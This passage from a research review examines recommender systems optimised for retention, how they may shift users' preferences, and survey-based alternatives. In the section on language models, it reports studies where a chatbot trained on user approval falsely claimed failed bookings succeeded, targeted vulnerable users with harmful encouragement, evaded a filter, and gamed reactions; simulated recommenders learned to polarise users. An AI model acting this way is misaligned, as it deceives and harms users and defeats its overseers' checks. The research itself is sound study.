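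The researchers then used each of these to adjust the recommender's existing reward. They measured variety by entropy, a quantity that is higher when viewing is spread evenly over many topics. If D is the entropy of a person's last two weeks of viewing, the reward for an item they watched became

original reward × exp[5 × (D with the item − D without it)].

Suppose someone has watched nine football videos and one cooking video. By this formula, a second cooking video would earn about 2.1 times its usual reward and a tenth football video about 0.9 times. The system still rewards videos the person will watch, but it rewards them more if they widen the person's viewing.

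In live tests, this change improved a measure of users' overall enjoyment and an estimate of how often they would visit in the long term, and both gains grew as the tests went on. In a separate test, the researchers multiplied the reward by 11 if a user soon returned to the homepage and watched something properly. Visits rose, mainly among previously infrequent users.

The paper assumes that people visit more often because their experience has improved. Even its measure of "high-quality" viewing is based on whether someone watches more than a set share of a video or for more than a set time, so the reward still depends indirectly on watch time.

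Pinterest, where people collect images and links called pins, has published the most detailed recent work. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) begins by defining a sustained rise in use as going from at most one active day in each of the two weeks before a given date to at least three in each of the two weeks after it. About 4 per cent of low-activity users met this definition.

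The engineers screened about a thousand measurements for ones that predicted such a rise. Saving pins and following a chain of related pins were good signs. Clicking on many pins looked like a good sign at first, but became a bad one once the engineers adjusted for how many pins each person had been shown. Rewarding the recommender for raw activity would have encouraged shallow browsing.

Engineers at Pinterest turned the results into "downstream rewards", which credit a recommendation with what the user does later in the session. If a user downloads or screenshots a pin, the pin that began the chain gets some credit, though less if the action comes further along. Other rewards penalise pins that people open and abandon almost at once, or favour pins outside a person's established interests. The engineers call the chain of related pins a "rabbit hole" but, unlike YouTube's critics, treat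 going deeper as a success.

The gains were small but statistically significant. In an experiment on Pinterest's home feed, rewarding downloads and screenshots raised both the number of weekly users and total time by 0.1 per cent. "Successful" sessions rose by 0.36 per cent, though a session counts as successful even if the user only searches or opens a pin. Like the other experiments there, this one ran for three to four weeks.

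The penalty for abandoned pins shows why the length of a test matters. The first version treated any pin closed within one second as a failure, and the overall figures for the home feed improved. Longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often and doing less on each visit. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest then halved the threshold for those users, and in a month-long test the number of daily and weekly users rose in every group of users. But a month is shorter than the 14 weeks it typically took infrequent visitors to become frequent ones in Google's study, so the evidence that downstream rewards improve retention over many months remains indirect.

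### Does retention solve the problem?

Retention does show when users leave because they are dissatisfied. When Facebook weakened its penalties for clickbait, its users became less active over two years, and Pinterest's first penalty drove away some of its less active users. Watch time per session might not have shown either loss. In other cases, how often someone comes back is a rough guide to how good the app is for them.

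| What happens to the person | Active days a month | Effect on a retention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the videos disappointing and leaves | 20 → 0 | Falls, as it should |
| Discovers videos they value and returns for more | 20 → 25 | Rises, as it should |
| Opens the app automatically and wishes they didn't | 20 → 25 | Rises |
| Learns what they needed and moves on | 20 → 5 | Falls |
| Never uses the app, but lives with its effects on public debate | 0 → 0 | No change |

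The second and third people look identical in the logs. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that using apps less for a while weakens the habit. If using them more strengthens it, a feed that gets people to watch more this month will bring some of them back next month whether or not they are glad of it. Pinterest found that people returned about two hours sooner after longer sessions, which could reflect enjoyment, habit or simply the fact that keen users do more of everything. (The next section asks whether a system rewarded for return visits would learn to encourage such habits.)

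Return visits are also a poor measure of how much a visit is worth. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep coming back until a visit is worth nothing to them. Return visits don't measure effects on opinions or on other people at all. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, a retention reward would have counted people's extra use in the algorithm's favour and ignored the shift in their political views. Hohnhold and colleagues likewise warn that experiments on users cannot capture the effects on advertisers and publishers or how they respond.

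The later outcome in a surrogate index doesn't have to be visits, however. Six months after a test began, a platform could ask a random sample of users how they were sleeping, or whether they regretted their time on the app, and look for early behaviour that predicted the answers. The sample would have to include people who had stopped using the app, whom ordinary tests tend to miss. In their studies, Google and Pinterest instead chose surrogates based on how well they predicted more frequent use.

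## Would a longer horizon give the system a reason to change its users?

A recommender can increase watch time by finding videos that suit a person's tastes, or by changing those tastes so that the person watches more. When the system's choices change what a user wants, researchers call it a preference shift. Changing someone's tastes takes time, so it rarely increases a reward that counts only the current session. A reward that covers weeks or months, as a retention reward does, also includes what the user watches after their tastes have changed. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, the system can learn to change users' tastes without anyone at the company intending it.

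In an invented example, a user with broad tastes watches 10 minutes a day. The feed then starts showing her only videos about one celebrity feud. She watches 6 minutes a day for the first three days, but by the fourth she is absorbed in the feud, and she watches 14 minutes a day from then on.

| Days counted | Minutes if her tastes stay broad | Minutes if the feed narrows them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 18 |
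| 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 14 | 140 | 172 |
| 30 | 300 | 396 |

Narrowing a user's tastes is worth less than leaving them broad over three days, the same over six, and clearly more over thirty. The result is similar if the system discounts each day by a factor γ instead of using a fixed end date. Broad tastes are then worth 10/(1 − γ) in total, and narrowing is worth [6(1 − γ³) + 14γ³]/(1 − γ). Narrowing is worth more when γ³ is above one half, or γ is above about 0.79.

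The change also has to last. If she lost interest in the feud after two days and went back to 10 minutes, the narrowing would never make up for the minutes it lost. As before, the minutes alone don't show whether she is worse off.

### How a short-sighted system can pick up long-term effects

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the obvious precaution, rewarding the system only for the next video, can fail. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in the data it receives. On a news site, for example, readers' interests might change, or some readers might leave and make the remaining audience easier to predict.

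"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It calls the incentive hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour however long it trained, for example because its reward covers too short a period to include the benefit. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

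Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program chooses to "cooperate" or "defect" in each round. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But a program that learns only from the current round's points should defect, and nearly all the programs trained in the ordinary way did.

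The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each program still learned only from its current points, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied more often. Large populations often ended up cooperating.

This happened even when the outer loop compared scores after every round. According to the researchers, a program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is already getting the benefit. A similar correlation misled one learning method that had no outer loop. In three of five runs, the method kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

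A platform that keeps the winners of its A/B tests is also running an outer loop, although Krueger and colleagues did not study such tests. Suppose one version of a feed happens to narrow people's tastes, as in the example above. Even if it had been trained only to predict the next video, it would win a two-week test by 172 minutes to 140, and the platform would launch it.

The researchers also simulated a news feed, assuming that showing people a topic always makes them more interested in it and that people visit more often when the top article interests them. Any recommender would change its users under these assumptions, so the experiment tested whether an outer loop makes the change larger. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user. The extra shift appeared only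 in recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that weak systems may not learn to raise their scores this way.

### A simulated feed that polarises people first

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study recommenders designed to plan ahead. They define "user tampering" as a strategy of changing people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. To test for it, they compare a recommender with the one the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on tastes. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one is exploiting its influence.

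Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned a point for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. The key assumption was that articles from the opposing side make people more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a 75 per cent chance. They based this on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

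The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. It used roughly the first quarter of the recommendations to find out which side the user was on. In the next quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy on left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, but not on centrists, because it could not polarise them.

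A much cruder recommender earned about as many clicks as the polarising strategy by choosing sources at random for ten recommendations and then sticking with whichever had done best. The polarising strategy therefore brought little benefit, yet training produced it every time the researchers repeated the process.

The two simulations make very different assumptions about people. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, showing someone right-wing articles makes them like right-wing articles more, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's, it makes a left-wing user more left-wing. Each system found the method of influence that the programmers had built into its simulation. This is good evidence that training can discover such methods, but it doesn't show which of them would work on real users, or how strongly.

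### Estimating the change before launch

A platform could try to use its own records to learn how people change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on past data about what users saw and chose. The model infers each user's tastes and how they change, and the platform can then simulate how those tastes would develop under a new recommender before anyone uses it.

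The platform also needs something to compare the result with. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would develop with a random feed, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They score every chosen item on how well it suits the user's current tastes and each of the baselines. A penalised recommender maximises the sum of the three scores, so it loses points for showing things that only the changed user would like.

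The test used simulated users whose preferences drift towards "convenient" ones, meaning those the feed can easily satisfy. The simulation also made users more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a system could score higher by moving people towards those tastes. The table gives the scores when the recommender could train directly on the simulated users.

| Score by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
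|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but users would have found its choices worthless before it changed them. The short-horizon system pushed users in the same direction, though not as far.

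The penalised long-horizon system has the best total, but it was trained to maximise that total, so the result shows that the training worked, not that users were better off. Its engagement was about 30 per cent lower than that of the unpenalised system. Carroll and colleagues call this sacrifice slight, but a platform that values gains of a fraction of a per cent would not consider it slight.

The method still worked when the recommender trained on a user model learned from 7,500 short histories. Its true total was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model underestimated the harm, scoring the unpenalised long-horizon system in the table at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but it ranked the systems in the right order. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting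 will be like that.

### Removing the incentive

A short horizon is the easiest remedy. In the narrowing example, with any horizon under six days, the system gets more watch time by leaving the user's tastes alone. But a platform that shortens the horizon also loses the benefits described in the previous section. A short horizon also doesn't prevent users from changing, as the table above shows, and an outer loop can undo its protection.

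Krueger and colleagues tried to block the outer loop by "context swapping", which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of its actions goes to another program. This worked well in their game, but not in their simulated news feed.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the long horizon but changes what counts towards the reward. A recommendation can affect later viewing directly, for example because a good video makes someone return tomorrow, or indirectly, by changing the person's tastes. A path-specific objective counts only the direct effects. To calculate it, the designer works out how much the person would watch if their tastes had developed as they would have under some default feed.

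In the narrowing example, the three days of feud videos still bring in 18 minutes in total. For the other 27 days, the system gets credit only for the 10 minutes a day that a user with broad tastes would watch. Narrowing her tastes then scores 18 + 270 = 288 over thirty days, less than the 300 for leaving her alone, so the system gains nothing by doing it.

The system can still respond to tastes that change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on an errand that finds a person blocking the shorter path beside a river. A path-specific objective gives the robot no reason to push the person into the river, but if the person falls in by accident, the robot will use the clear path. Similarly, a recommender could respond to an interest in astronomy that a user developed at school, but it would have no incentive to create that interest.

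When Farquhar and colleagues applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' news-feed simulation, interests drifted more slowly and predictions were about as accurate as before. But interests still drifted, and they did so even when the feed chose articles at random. Removing an incentive to change people does not necessarily prevent them from changing. If the videos someone finds most interesting today also happen to radicalise them, a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still show those videos.

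The method is also hard to apply, because the designer needs a causal map of how recommendations, tastes and viewing affect one another, and some way of observing tastes. Experiments can measure the path-specific effect only when it appears within one step. Otherwise, the designer has to rely on simulations or further assumptions. Penalties like those of Carroll and colleagues also depend on a model of users, and they discourage every departure from the baseline, including good ones.

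### Which changes are legitimate?

Every feed changes people somewhat, as do teachers, friends and libraries, so a remedy has to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines, users' original tastes and a random feed, and neither does this well. Judging by original tastes would make a teenager whose interests mature look manipulated. A random feed isn't neutral either, because in their simulation it also moved users, in roughly the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

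It is also unclear whether the user's judgement before or after the change should count. The user with broad tastes might be appalled to learn that she will spend her evenings on a celebrity feud, but a month later she might be glad of it. Someone whom a feed has introduced to opera would also be glad of the change. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, but watch time doesn't record why a person changed their mind.

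*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence what people want. Each one either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a compromise called "bounded influence", which limits how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. Such limits could prevent large, rapid changes without anyone having to decide which tastes are better. But the system still has to measure change against a baseline, and the paper accepts that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

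### Do real platforms do this?

Sceptics can reply that nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations whose designers made manipulation possible and rewarded it. Carroll and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The field experiments on political attitudes show that a feed can change some opinions, but they don't show that any recommender learned to change them because doing so increased its reward.

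Deployed systems may also plan too little for the problem to arise. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest chose not to use reinforcement learning for their long-term rewards, partly because it needs carefully designed rewards and high-quality data. Their system does not search for a sequence of pins that would change a user over a month.

Even a system that aims at distant outcomes may have too little signal to learn from. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tried to train a chatbot to maximise predicted long-term retention. The gain was less than half that from a mixture of short-term signals, because the retention predictions hardly differed between possible replies. Recommenders trained on retention face much the same difficulty.

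Changes in the logs can also be misleading. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* points out that when a platform temporarily promotes some kind of content, the recommender learns from people's responses and shows them a different feed afterwards. If they keep watching more of that content, their tastes may have changed, or the system may have updated its estimate of tastes they already had. Either could explain the lasting rise in news viewing that Yu and colleagues found on YouTube. The design of Google's advertising experiments could separate the two explanations.

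The sceptical reply is a strong argument against the idea that today's feeds carry out elaborate plans to change their users, but a weaker one against the idea that A/B tests favour versions that change them, since this requires no planning by the recommender. For this selection to matter, users' preferences would have to shift enough to affect a test's result, and quickly enough to do so before the test ended. No published experiment has established either.

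### Language models trained on users' approval

The closest tests outside recommender systems involve chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get approval from simulated users. Meta had already trained the model to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies.

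Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to encourage users who wanted an excuse to take drugs. In therapy-style conversations, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

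The safeguards helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up to three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began discouraging people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

These results show that a model trained on approval can learn to identify a small group of vulnerable people and treat them differently, which an average over all users would hide. They are weaker evidence about long horizons, because most of the harm came from exploiting weaknesses that users already had, over one or two exchanges. Extending the horizon to as many as ten steps added little, apparently because training became unstable. In the test most like the narrowing example, the model advised people on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. People who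 tried it enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic.

Evidence from real users is milder. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions. In a live A/B test, the version with the most weight on this goal received 28 per cent more of them. Its tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests. With too much weight on the reactions, a model could learn to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The sign-off exploits that habit to earn hearts, but there is no sign that it changed anyone. *Position* (2026), which argues that companies should train language models for users'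 well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) is the most recent follow-up to the work by Williams and colleagues. In two of the original tests, on political questions and on advice about risky actions, every user was gameable. The new study added users who were not, so that a model could learn to tell the two groups apart by how entrenched their politics seemed or how much they wanted validation. It found that safety training can increase or reduce the harmful behaviour a model learns, depending on how researchers design the test. A company therefore can't assume that safety training that reduced manipulation in one product will do the same in another.

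## What happens when a feed follows what users say they want?

A platform can ask people what they want to see instead of inferring it from what they watch. Their answers are called stated preferences, as opposed to the revealed preferences that platforms infer from watch time. If the two usually agreed, a feed built on answers would look much like one built on behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of feed on Twitter.

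In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the top ten posts in their engagement-based feed and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. For each post, shown in random order, they judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also said whether the post expressed hostility to the other side and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick out favourable results.

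| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all posts | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wanted such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
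| Reader wanted such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Milli and her co-authors had expected the engagement-based feed to leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its algorithms partly on whether users came back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on this feed than on the chronological one. Users also slightly preferred its posts overall, but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed.

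The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. The algorithm had also influenced which accounts they followed, so it affected the chronological feed as well.

### A feed rebuilt from people's answers

The researchers then used the ratings to simulate a feed. A post scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and the ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed. If someone wanted seven of the twenty posts, was indifferent to eight and rejected five, the feed would contain the seven they wanted and three of the eight, picked at random.

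The feed ranked by what users said they wanted was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and its posts left readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

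When several posts had the same score, the researchers favoured those without hostility to the other side instead of choosing at random. In the example above, the last three places would go to the least hostile of the eight posts the user was indifferent to. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side or less of what they had asked for.

The simulated feed could draw on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could search far more posts and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

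### Automatic and deliberate choices

People may engage with posts they don't want because they react before they think. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied this through favouritism towards people of one's own race or religion. In their model, the probability that someone engages with a post is

1/(1 + exp[−u(1 − bg)]).

Here u is the post's value to the user, and g is 1 if the author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise. The bias, b, is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose two posts both have u = 2, one from the user's own group and one from another. The user engages with the first 88 per cent of the time. They engage with the second 86 per cent of the time when they choose carefully (b = 0.1) and 80 per cent when they choose quickly (b = 0.3). An algorithm trained on quick choices would therefore rank the second post too low. Because recommenders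 learn from many users at once, even a user without this bias could get a biased ranking.

In a laboratory experiment, participants chose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested one group or another. Participants favoured their own group more when they had to rush, and a recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on unhurried choices.

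Agan and her co-authors then audited two Facebook algorithms. People scroll through the News Feed fairly automatically, but decide more deliberately whom to add from "People You May Know". In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race above posts by friends of another race, even when the user wanted to see both equally. The researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

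The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the laboratory experiment is better evidence that haste is the cause. Participants in the audits might also have hidden their prejudices when they said which posts they wanted. But they did not know the study was about discrimination, and hiding prejudice should have affected the results for friend suggestions too.

Ranking posts by what users said they wanted made the simulated Twitter feed more one-sided, but would have made the Facebook feed less so. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may avoid political opponents partly by deliberate choice. If so, asking people what they want can correct only the biases they would reject.

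### How a few answers become a score for every video

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Someone who spends 20 minutes on a five-star video and 40 minutes on a two-star one has an hour of watch time but only 20 minutes of valued watchtime. YouTube uses a model to predict the missing ratings, and checks it against some real ratings that it keeps out of the training data.

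In April 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced an internal measure called "quality watch time", which also affected search results, advertising and payments to creators. Their sources said the company had not yet decided how to calculate it. "Valued watchtime" may be a later version of the same idea, but YouTube has not published enough to confirm this.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the process in more detail for Facebook's short videos.

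1. Each day, Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks one question, how well the video just shown matches the viewer's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. It weights the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't.
3. It converts each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it. The inputs include predictions that the main ranking model already makes about the user's behaviour.
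4. The small model estimates the probability of a yes for each candidate video, and the ranking formula promotes or demotes the video accordingly.

Weighting survey answers matters because keen users may respond more often. Suppose they make up half the audience but give 80 per cent of the answers. If 70 per cent of their answers are favourable and only 40 per cent of other users' are, the raw average is 64 per cent. Giving each half of the audience equal weight lowers it to 55 per cent. Weighting can't correct for differences the platform doesn't measure, such as a bad mood that makes someone dismiss the survey.

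The small model can learn from relatively few answers because the main model has already learned from a huge number of viewings. But the small model relies heavily on predicted behaviour. If a viewer would behave the same way with two videos but enjoy one and regret the other, the small model can tell them apart only if its other inputs, such as the videos' content, reveal the difference.

Meta's new model for guessing whether a video matched someone's interests was right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.5 per cent for its old rule. Of the videos the model labelled as matches, 63.2 per cent were, up from 48.3 per cent under the old rule. Together with the share of true matches the model found, these figures imply that about 39 per cent of the rated videos were matches. A rule that rejected every video would therefore have been right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more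 often than Meta's old rule.

Predictions elsewhere are rough too. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, so they accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in those answers. Rough predictions can still improve a feed on average. In a test with more than 10 million users, Meta reports 5.4 per cent more high ratings, 6.84 per cent fewer low ones and 5.2 per cent more engagement. *USM* (2024), which corrected a survey model for bias on another live platform, reports that dislikes fell by 2.57 per cent and user reports by 1.75 per cent.

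### Which question should a platform ask?

The wording of a survey question can change the result considerably. Participants in the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that answers differed greatly between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get ratings below 4 on a five-point scale. A YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

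Users may also describe the viewer they would like to be. Someone who asks for more documentaries may still prefer comedy after a long day, and a feed that took the request literally would serve them badly. Asking about a particular video right after it ends probably reduces this problem, because the person is judging something they have just seen. But that is too early to capture any regret they feel the next morning.

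*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, compares three survey questions on a large social media platform. The researchers asked them after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped, and collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. They then tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day.

| Question | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
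|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. Bakhshi and her co-authors conclude that it captures value the others miss, but the result may also reflect habit. Someone who opens the app out of habit can truthfully say they are very likely to return, whatever they think of the video. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to asking for the viewer's considered judgement, but the answers did not significantly improve the forecast. A platform that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts retention may therefore end up with another measure of retention.

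To use the answers in ranking, the researchers trained a model to estimate the probability, p, that a user would say they were likely to return. A video gets a fixed bonus if p is above 0.76 and a penalty of β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38. A video with p between those values keeps its original score, so uncertain predictions do not affect the ranking. If β were 0.5, for example, a video with p = 0.2 would lose 0.09 points.

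In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain. Clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent and reported content by 1.36 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that users benefit in the longer term.

In 2024, five of the seven platforms at a workshop were already using surveys about individual items. Several said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. There was better evidence that surveys could change what people saw. When Facebook included predicted answers to a "worth your time" question in its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent over 15 days.

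### When viewers approve of something harmful

Even a perfect survey would measure only the viewer's satisfaction. YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and scientific subjects, it therefore asks human evaluators to judge qualities such as the expertise and reputation behind a video, trains a model on their judgements, and lets the model's output override satisfaction.

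The problem is worst among devoted audiences. Bergen and Shaw quote the researcher Becca Lewis, who found more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. A score based on viewers' approval would be high for this channel. People can also use ratings to protest, as when large numbers of viewers clicked dislike on YouTube's own review of 2018 over its policies towards creators.

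Most platforms give some weight to quality scores, which don't depend on who is watching. These can reduce engagement in the short term. Many workshop participants had found that higher-quality items attracted less engagement, and some said the conflict between quality and engagement was stronger for politics and health. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares. The participants still believed that many quality scores increase retention in the long run, as they seem to have done in Facebook's two-year experiment with clickbait.

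Quality scores protect people whose interests aren't reflected in a viewer's survey answers, but they also give the company more power to decide what counts as good. Some participants said that survey answers can make that power easier to defend, because a platform can show that users themselves consider the demoted content poor. This defence may be weaker than it sounds, since a company can reword the question until the answers support a decision it has already made.

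### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook gave comments and reactions more weight in its ranking to try to improve people's experience without asking them about every post.

Internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that users hardly noticed the benefit. In a 2018 test, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent compared with those who kept the old ranking. According to a 2019 document, changes in satisfaction, relevance and whether people saw posts from those important to them were non-significant or barely significant. A survey of 100,000 people, with a comparison group held back from the change for six months, found no difference in general well-being.

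Like Facebook's other tests of the change, these comparisons could not detect the shift in what political parties posted. The ranking may therefore have made public debate worse even though the measured difference in well-being was zero.

The null result is also typical of broad surveys. Workshop participants said that ranking changes usually move measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Answers to narrower questions change more easily. For example, a platform can reduce the number of teenagers who report unwanted contact from strangers without detectably changing teenagers' general well-being.

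### Do user controls work?

Buttons such as "not interested" let people state a preference without waiting for a survey, but most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults matter much more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn this setting on, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

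In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44 per cent didn't know about the "Not interested" button. They also tested YouTube's controls with sock puppet accounts. Each account watched videos on an assigned topic until they filled more of its homepage, then used a single method repeatedly to remove them. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations on average.

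Real users had much less success. *Does This Button Work?*, an audit by Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, used data from 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, the dislike button 12 per cent, and "Not interested" 11 per cent.

Mozilla's audit counted unwanted videos that resurfaced over time, whereas the sock-puppet audit tested how well persistent use of a button could clear a homepage. A sock puppet that rejects every video on a topic also gives YouTube a clearer and more consistent signal than a person, who may click the button once and then watch something similar the next day. Together, the results suggest that the buttons can work for someone who uses them persistently, but that ordinary use achieves little.

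YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, a spokesperson said YouTube's controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The simulated Twitter feed gives this concern some support, since it dropped posts from the other side when it followed people's ratings. The concern is less convincing as a reason to keep showing injury videos to someone who has asked not to see them.

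TikTok's users have made similar complaints about its "Not interested" button, including that it fails to stop potentially damaging videos. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) develops a way to audit these controls with sock puppets in TikTok's mobile app, where earlier audits had mostly used the website. It warns that even if a button has a detectable effect, the effect may be smaller than users expect. (The next section covers the European Commission's view of TikTok's controls.)

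Even rare clicks can be useful if a platform learns from them across all its users. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes partly from clicks on the small cross in the corner of a post. Using the model to help rank posts improved answers to the "worth your time" question by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. But groups can abuse such a system by coordinating to report or block opponents, so some platforms limit how much these clicks count.

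### Ranking for approval across political divides

Bridging-based ranking, another way to protect people other than the viewer, favours posts that opposing groups both like. Suppose 95 per cent of Democrats and 15 per cent of Republicans approve of one post, while half of each party approves of another. If the parties are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 55 per cent compared with 50. If the platform instead multiplies the two approval rates, the first scores 0.14 and the second 0.25, so the second ranks higher.

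Twitter used a related method to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts. Its researchers found that notes supported by people who usually disagree with each other were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher in quality.

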